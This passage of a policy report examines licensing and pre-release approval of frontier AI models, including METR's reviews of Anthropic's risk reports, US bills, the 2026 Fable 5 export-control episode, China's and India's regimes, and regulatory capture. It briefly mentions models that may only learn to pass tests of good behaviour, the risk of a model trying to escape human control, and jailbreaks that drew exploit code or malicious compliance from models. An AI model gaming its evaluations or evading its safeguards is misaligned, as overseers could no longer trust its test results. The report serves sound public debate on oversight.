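METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

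Their review was fairly limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though Jurkovic and colleagues say it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. A government regulator should have more access than this and should not need the company's consent to publish its decision.

The review shows how much approval would depend on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's models would probably have passed if a regulator had to show that a model was dangerous before refusing it, but they might have failed if the company had to show convincingly that they were safe, even though METR thought the risk was low. Drug companies carry that burden, and can meet it because trials measure fairly well-understood risks in large numbers of patients.

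METR had greater access when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. A regulator would face the same conflict, since the public can't check an approval if the most important evidence is secret.

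Better access would not solve the scientific problem of measuring risk. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Companies publish models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of the ability to do AI research had become too easy to show how much more capable its models were becoming.

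For now, tests can best support an approval when they show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as the knowledge needed to make a particular weapon. That argument weakens as models become more capable, and further training or better tools can give an existing model the ability it lacked. An approval based on such tests should therefore be temporary, perhaps lasting six months, and should lapse early if someone finds a way to make the model much more capable.

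### Four plans for the United States

The table compares four American proposals for controlling individual models: two bills, a draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026, and a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

| Plan | Before training | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | Developer must join a testing programme | No separate check | Developer must be taking part, but there is no pass mark |
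| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development stops until a new agency has set rules | Agency monitors models for dangerous abilities | Agency reviews models |
| Senate draft | No check reported | No check reported | Government could block some models |
| Amodei's plan | Government could block risky training | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | Risk assessment and outside testing |

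The Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, comes closest to the gradual approach that Carpenter and Ezell recommend. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to hand over a model's code, training data and weights at the department's request.

The U.S. Senate bill does not give the department the power to refuse a release, although news coverage suggested that developers would need federal clearance. A company that cooperated fully could release its model even if the test results were alarming. The Secretary of Energy would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licences, and the programme would end after seven years. The bill provides no new money for the tests. It was still in committee in March 2026, when Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor, and the AI industry's opposition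 might stop it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, and other advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the firm.

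Personal penalties as severe as 20 years in prison would give engineers and executives a strong reason to refuse an illegal project, but they would need a much clearer definition of what is illegal. The summary defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Some existing models arguably do that already, and the definition also covers systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

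The Senate draft would leave companies free to release models unless the government objected. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The reported power covers release, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also restrict training and internal use. The negotiators (John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar) had not published a text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

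*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) focuses more than the other plans on what happens inside a company. It calls for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give evaluators time to look for problems before they could carry over to the next model.

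Anthropic has promised to try a shorter version itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Both measures help show that a developer can tolerate some delay, but Anthropic chose their lengths and could abandon either. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

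The AI companies also disagree about whether a failed test should stop a release. In June, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that failed. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, did not let the evaluator block a release (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The institute also found that OpenAI's plan depended on definitions of dangerous thresholds and on assessors that mostly did not exist yet. A regulator with a veto would need these definitions and assessors even more, because a company could challenge every refusal in court.

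## What happened when governments controlled the release of individual models?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, without a new law, a published test or an independent assessor. China has reviewed chatbots before their public launch since 2023, and India briefly demanded permission for untested models in 2024. The value of such controls depends on whether developers can read the standard in advance, how long a decision takes, whether anyone can appeal it, and whether the models become safer.

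### The order that disclaimed licensing

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit flaws in software. This ability prompted the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic espionage, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

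Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and could help officials choose those partners. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

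The order also included a disclaimer that nothing in that section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The section gave officials no new power to require licences, but it did not forbid them to use their existing powers, which another clause expressly preserved. The order gave companies no rights they could enforce in court.

### What the Commerce Department required, and what Anthropic did

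On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's main requirement, that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country or any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company didn't comply.

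The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic cut off everyone, so some accounts describe a ban on foreign users and others a complete shutdown. The order defined foreigners broadly. It applied to a customer in Paris, a foreign student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not to American citizens. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a lawsuit over the order, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

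Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often sent such letters to chip makers about particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world. The letter also treated sending a prompt to a model as a kind of export. The department had previously advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.

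### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a jailbreak, or a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model.

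Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The administration blamed the company. A US official told reporters that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the company's chief executive had rejected requests to fix or halt the model, according to Digital Today. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing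 body. Kessler also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but the rules do not require them to approve an "is informed" letter.

A regulator has good reason to act quickly when a company refuses to fix a dangerous flaw. But outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic did this unless they see the government's evaluation and its requests to the company.

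### How the restrictions ended

On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). One of them, Jay Obernolte, later became a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. The four asked what evidence Lutnick had, whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. A developer should be able to find the answers to such questions before it releases a model.

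Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to a list of approved organisations and to let Anthropic's foreign staff use it. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Allowing Mythos 5 back first makes sense if the main concern was who used the model, since officials could check a short list of organisations but not the millions of people who might use Fable 5.

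Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Lawyers at the firm Spencer Fane point out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Their client, Legion LegalTech, had sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, so it produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

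The clearest safety gain was a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards hardly called for emergency action. The order may still have produced the fix sooner, especially if the company had been refusing to make it. But organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks.

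### OpenAI's limited preview

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave about 20 companies access to GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent officials the names of possible customers and the officials gave feedback. OpenAI called this a short-term step that should not become the default, saying it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer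 systems.

CAISI tested the model over the next two weeks while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when to release their models.

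It is hard to tell whether the 13-day preview made GPT-5.6 safer. OpenAI had already found that the model could discover the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but could not complete one. The company planned two more weeks of human testing before the wider launch. That testing may have found problems, but neither OpenAI nor the government announced a specific flaw that the delay had allowed them to fix.

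The government also seems to have treated similar models differently. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model whose hacking ability rivalled that of Mythos, with much less political resistance, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). The difference may be justified, since OpenAI aimed the update at cybersecurity specialists and Amazon had reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. But Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. Without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor the officials could easily show whether the company had been singled out.

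### A licence in all but name?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing. Officials decided what a model had to achieve, who could use it early and when the public could have it. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models offline, so it had good reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

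The think tank mainly worries that a president could abuse this power. Its hypothetical example is a president who secretly gives the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. The organisation has long criticised Trump, but it accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure and a right to go to court.

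Some of the criticism comes from people closer to the administration. Roytburg and Nolan reported that Dean Ball, who had advised Trump on AI, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules.

The administration replies that testing is voluntary and that the June order disclaims licensing. This is true for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but not for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic needed a licence to provide to foreigners. Kessler also weakened the claim that the wider system was voluntary when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the route in the June order. A company that hears this may feel it has to comply with a request.

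### The framework that nobody could photograph

The White House finished its voluntary framework in early August and went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August. It refused to publish the text, Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. People at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they later had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

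Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) described some of the framework's contents, citing people who attended the briefings. The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, although their release is the hardest to reverse. It also has no process for companies to tell the public about incidents that a model causes before its release.

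Some secrecy is reasonable. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well on them, and attackers might learn from the questions. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the definitions, the deadlines and a way to challenge a result. According to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026), companies outside the briefings might not volunteer without those details, because they wouldn't know what they were agreeing to.

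The framework was still secret around 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and a lawsuit over the secrecy had begun by then. A voluntary accord followed later that month, but it cannot remove the Commerce Department's legal power to send another letter like the one Anthropic received. The new arrangements have not stopped major releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

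### China's filing system

China has a much more regular system. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. The filing works as a licence, because a company generally can't launch such a service until officials accept it. Companies that build a model only for their own use, or do not offer it to the Chinese public, are exempt.

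A company first tests its own service and writes a report. It sends the report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and the rules it gave the people who labelled its training data. Provincial officials check the documents and try out the model, then pass the application to the national office for a final decision. An app that uses a model already on the national list can follow a simpler local procedure.

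A public technical standard from February 2024 describes the tests. It lists 31 risks, including political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and sets pass marks. If a company tests its model on 300 questions the model should refuse and 300 it should answer, the model must refuse at least 285 of the first group and no more than 15 of the second. The limit on refusals in the second group stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

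Baidu, a Chinese search company, unveiled its Ernie Bot chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, 238 of them that year. Approval can still take months. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that staff had asked other companies what to change. The Interim Measures provide no appeal process. A company could try to use China's general procedures for challenging official decisions, but it would be suing the regulator that has to approve its next service.

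The system probably makes chatbots follow the government's political line more closely, which is much of its purpose. There is less evidence that it prevents severe harm. The 2024 standard mentions dangers such as self-replication and help with biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for them. In 2025 CAISI tested models from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the comparison. CAISI belongs to a rival government, and it ran DeepSeek's published weights without the filters on the company's own app, though anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

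### India's two-week rule

On 1 March 2024 India's technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also asked for labels warning that such models could make mistakes. The advisory followed a row over the answer Google's Gemini chatbot gave to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

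The ministry had not explained how to apply, what standards a model had to meet or how quickly officials would reply. Every AI model makes mistakes, so "unreliable" could have covered all of them. Founders of start-ups protested, and within three days a minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the requirement applied only to large platforms. Lawyers also doubted that an advisory could legally require permission. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that still required labels but not permission.

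### Speed, standards and safety

The table compares the four cases. For India, it shows how long the rule lasted, because the ministry withdrew the rule before any approval process had begun.

| Case | Could developers read the standard? | How long did it take? | Was there a clear way to appeal? | Did safety visibly improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No | 18 days until restrictions ended | No | Slightly: Anthropic blocked one jailbreak |
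| GPT-5.6 | No | 13 days from preview to public release | No | Unclear: the model had extra testing |
| China's filings | Yes, in detail from 2024 | Often months | No special procedure | Mostly through control of political content |
| India's advisory | No | 14 days until withdrawal | No | No |

The American decisions were quick, but officials dealt with only two developers and gave them a great deal of attention. OpenAI could afford to keep experts in Washington for two weeks, but a small company might not be able to. CAISI could hardly give each applicant as much attention if it had hundreds of them, as China's regulator does.

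China's experience suggests that a government can publish a usable standard and apply it to many models. The regulator mainly measured whether models refused to produce forbidden content, and it got models that refused. An American standard that tested only for hacking could similarly miss a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

None of the four gave developers a reliable way to challenge a decision. A right of appeal would be useful only if appeals were decided quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a challenge to an emergency order could take 30 days, longer than the 18 days Anthropic waited to get its models back.

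## Would AI licensing protect the leading companies from competition?

OpenAI and Microsoft were already ahead of most rivals when they asked for AI licences in 2023, and smaller companies suspected that the licences would keep them out. Stability AI, a maker of open-weight models, told Axios that summer that it was wary of a rule that let "a handful of firms" continue advanced research and made it hard for everyone else. Senator Hawley wanted licences, but not a regime that "only the major corporate players can comply with". The large companies disagreed about licensing. Google and IBM preferred to have existing agencies regulate AI, and IBM warned that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle".

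A leading company can gain from strict rules that its rivals can't afford to follow, or from weak rules that hardly affect it. Critics of licensing usually warn about strict rules, while many experts on AI policy worry more about weak ones.

### What licences did for broadcasters

Tom Wheeler bases his opposition to AI licensing on his time at the FCC, which has issued more than three million licences to use radio frequencies. He writes in a Brookings essay that these licences enriched their holders by shutting out competitors, and that the holders turned their wealth into political power. Broadcasters originally had duties in return for their licences, such as promoting a diversity of voices, but over the years the industry got officials to weaken or drop those duties.

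His point about exclusion applies only partly to AI. Two radio stations can't use the same frequency in the same town, so a broadcasting licence has to exclude somebody, but a government could license every AI company that met its standard. His point about duties is more worrying, because licensed AI companies could also press officials year after year to relax the conditions of their licences.

Wheeler would prefer a new agency that sets standards of behaviour for everyone who offers AI. That could be harder on small firms than the licence Altman proposed, which would have applied only above a certain scale.

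### A board with few employers behind it

A board that licensed AI engineers could protect its members' pay, as Stigler's theory predicts, and could also protect their employers. Suppose the board has ten seats and, as Sharma suggests, gives half to practising engineers. If three companies employ 80 percent of licensed engineers, and the board fills those five seats at random, on average four will go to employees of those companies. Some of the other five members may be former employees who still own shares in the three companies.

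These members could limit the number of licences indirectly, for example by requiring two years of supervised work on a frontier model. That sounds sensible, but only a few companies could provide such work, so a start-up would have to hire its engineers from its rivals. Sharma expects personal licences to help competition, since engineers can take them to a new company. Under this rule, however, the established companies would largely decide who got a licence.

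### A cost that large companies barely notice

The charge of capture came up again in November 2026, when Amodei published his plan for frontier AI legislation. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that it would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and start-ups can't.

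Suppose that meeting a licence's conditions has a fixed cost of $20 million a year for every company, to pay for auditors, security staff and lawyers. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on the licence. A company with $50 million would spend 40 percent, and would probably have to give up the business or sell itself to a larger rival.

A high spending trigger removes most of this problem. If the licence applied only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI, the company with $50 million in revenue would normally be exempt. It could spend that much only with very rich investors, and the $20 million would then be at most 2 percent of its AI spending.

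Sacks also said that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. This would be a strong objection to a rule that required approval of every model. If each review cost $1 million, a firm selling 50 custom models that each earn $2 million a year would spend half a year's revenue on approvals, while a developer earning $10 billion from one model would spend 0.01% of that. But Amodei's plan concerns frontier AI, so it would affect such small firms only if lawmakers defined the frontier too broadly. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and alter. Exempting small models would help small firms, but other laws would have to address that danger.

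Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, after Sacks accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI" (the DMV issues driving licences in many American states). In a post that the newsletter The Code archived, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and help smaller ones. His examples included stricter tests for the most capable models and California's SB 53, which exempts small companies from its main requirements.

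Amodei's November plan would also slow the leader, which would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would give competitors time to catch up. But Anthropic already writes long risk reports and has begun to host outside evaluators, so it would have less to change than a rival of the same size that does neither.

Critics on both the right and the left share some of Sacks's suspicion. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argued that Amodei's rules would probably entrench his company. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), in the left-leaning New Republic, called for regulation but warned against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

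A company's support for a rule does not show that the rule is bad. If a careful developer spends a month testing each model and a careless one spends a day, the careless one can launch sooner and take the careful one's customers. The careful developer and the public would gain from a law that made both developers test properly. A better test of a rule is whether it reduces a serious danger, and whether a less burdensome rule would do so equally well.

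Sacks thinks product liability would be a better way to discipline AI companies than an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Liability would spare start-ups the cost of seeking approval. But a company worth $50 million can't pay for a billion-dollar catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one.

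### The company about to cross the line

A spending trigger protects small companies until they grow. Cedar, the invented company that sells AI tools to law firms, has now reached $1 billion a year in AI spending. Suppose every extra dollar it spends brings in $1.10. Spending another $100 million would earn it $10 million, but would also bring it under the licence, which would cost $20 million. Growing would pay off only if Cedar spent more than $1.2 billion. Unless it can make that jump, it will do better to stay at $1 billion, which would benefit the larger companies that crossed the line long ago.

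Waiting for a permit could hurt Cedar much more than paying for one. If it had rented chips for $50 million a month and the regulator took six months to decide, the idle chips would cost $300 million, or 15 times the annual cost of the licence. Meanwhile, its larger competitors would already have their permits.

Lawmakers could make the licensing threshold easier to cross by letting companies apply early, setting a deadline for the regulator's decision and introducing duties in stages, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers already do. They should also make the leading companies qualify on the same terms as newcomers. Exempting them would give them the same advantage that a grandfather clause gives electricians who are already working when licensing begins.

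### Officials who need the companies' help

Officials who approve individual models need to understand them, and much of the expertise is inside the companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn for advice to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Their advice can distort regulation even if everyone is honest. If an official asks a leading developer how to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon, the developer will probably recommend the test it already uses. A rival's model with an unusual design might fail that test despite being just as safe. The test might also miss a weakness that all the leading models share.

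Officials could also use approvals to reward friends and punish critics. A company that hopes to get a model approved has a reason not to criticise the government. When the government treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently in June 2026, outsiders couldn't rule out favouritism because there was no published standard.

Amodei's June plan for letting the government block unsafe models includes some protection against abuse. According to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he would limit this power to four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three) and add safeguards against political favouritism. A short list helps because an official would have to link each refusal to one of those dangers, but it would help much less if the official could keep the evidence secret.

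Other industries, as well as AI companies, would try to influence a regulator. Ball points out that AI threatens the economic interests of education, health care, law and the media, all of which could press a central regulator to hold AI back. An agency could therefore protect law firms from AI companies, including start-ups that sell cheaper legal advice. Ball also argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers against competitors in recent decades, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage.

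### The case for worrying about weak rules

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, showed experts a list of ways in which AI companies can influence American policy and asked which mattered most. They held 17 anonymous interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in January and February 2024. The experts included one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. Four interviews were with European organisations. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

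Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was an important motive. One said AI developers had no reason to build regulatory barriers because their products were not yet commercially successful, which is no longer true. The other thought such barriers made little difference when a training run cost a billion dollars, an argument that has held up better, at least for frontier models.

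The experts mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the interviews. This means influencing which questions policymakers ask, for example by telling them that regulation would let China win. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academic research in 10. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force their competitors to catch up.

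Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The researchers interviewed 17 experts or groups of experts, who were not chosen at random. The interviews show what these people believed in early 2024, but not how much any company changed a law. The United States also had no general-purpose AI regulation in force to capture at the time.

Wei and colleagues also cite lobbying records, which are firmer evidence that industry tries to influence regulation, though not that it succeeds. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. Smaller companies lobby too. Cédric O, a former senior French official, co-founded the AI start-up Mistral and then pushed for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

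However, Brookings published Wheeler's attack on the kind of licence Microsoft wanted, even though Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to the think tank.

More recent studies differ on how far industry influence goes. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading companies' control over regulation as a threat to the rule of law. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower idea that companies overwhelm officials with technical information, using 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. After adjusting for comment length, it found that businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and law.

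This suggests that companies do not capture AI regulation through public comments alone. The study did not cover private meetings or campaign donations, and it measured what people sent to officials rather than what officials did with it. Tran and colleagues cite another study, of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of the times agencies referred to comments, they did not change the binding text. A company that wants to change a rule may do better to influence it before officials publish a draft.

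### Factories that chose their own auditors

Regulators can also get weak results if companies choose their own inspectors. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer would hire a licensed IVO "of its choice", as King puts it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the harm done by a similar arrangement in India and tested a fix.

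Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who had to measure their pollution three times a year. The state certified the auditors and could remove those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But each factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

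The two-year experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories and randomly assigned each an auditor. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the most accurate auditors earned more. The other factories continued under the old system.

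Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. When the colleges repeated the measurements, they found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were at or just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors made up numbers that would not attract attention. Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new system reduced these false results by about 80 percent.

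Factories under the new system also polluted less, probably because they expected the state to receive more truthful reports. Their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories reduced theirs the most. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the change in reporting seems to come from better incentives rather than better auditors.

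The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem, because its main safeguards for IVOs are licensing and the threat of removal for dishonesty, and Gujarat already used both with its auditors. Congress could instead make developers pay into a common fund and let the Under Secretary assign the IVOs. If companies paid in proportion to their AI spending, the fund would also reduce the burden on a company that had only just crossed the threshold.

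The Gujarat system would be harder to run for AI. A second inspector can measure a factory's smoke again, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a developer's precautions are adequate. A second team could still repeat specific tests, such as trying to get round a model's safeguards. Random assignment would also achieve little with only two or three IVOs, whereas Gujarat's experiment involved more than 30 audit firms each year. It would also weaken the competition that King expects will improve IVOs, unless the Under Secretary gave more work to those whose findings were confirmed by a second check.

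Duflo and colleagues tested their changes only as a package, so they could not show which one mattered most. They think the changes depend on each other. Repeating the measurements, for example, helps less if the auditor still needs the factory to hire it again. Congress should therefore be careful about copying only the cheapest change.

### Which design is most exposed?

The table ranks the three designs separately for each kind of capture, because a design that is good for small companies may still be easy for large ones to weaken.

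| Risk | Licence for all AI engineers | Company permit with a high spending trigger | Approval of each frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers can't get in | High: board members gain when licences are scarce | Low, except for companies near the trigger | Medium: higher if the rule also covers small models |
| Officials favour some companies | Low: everyone takes the same exam | Medium: officials make few decisions, but large ones | High: every release needs a separate decision |
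| Rules or checks are too weak | High: engineers discipline their colleagues | High if companies choose their own verifiers | Medium: officials have a veto but depend on developers' knowledge |

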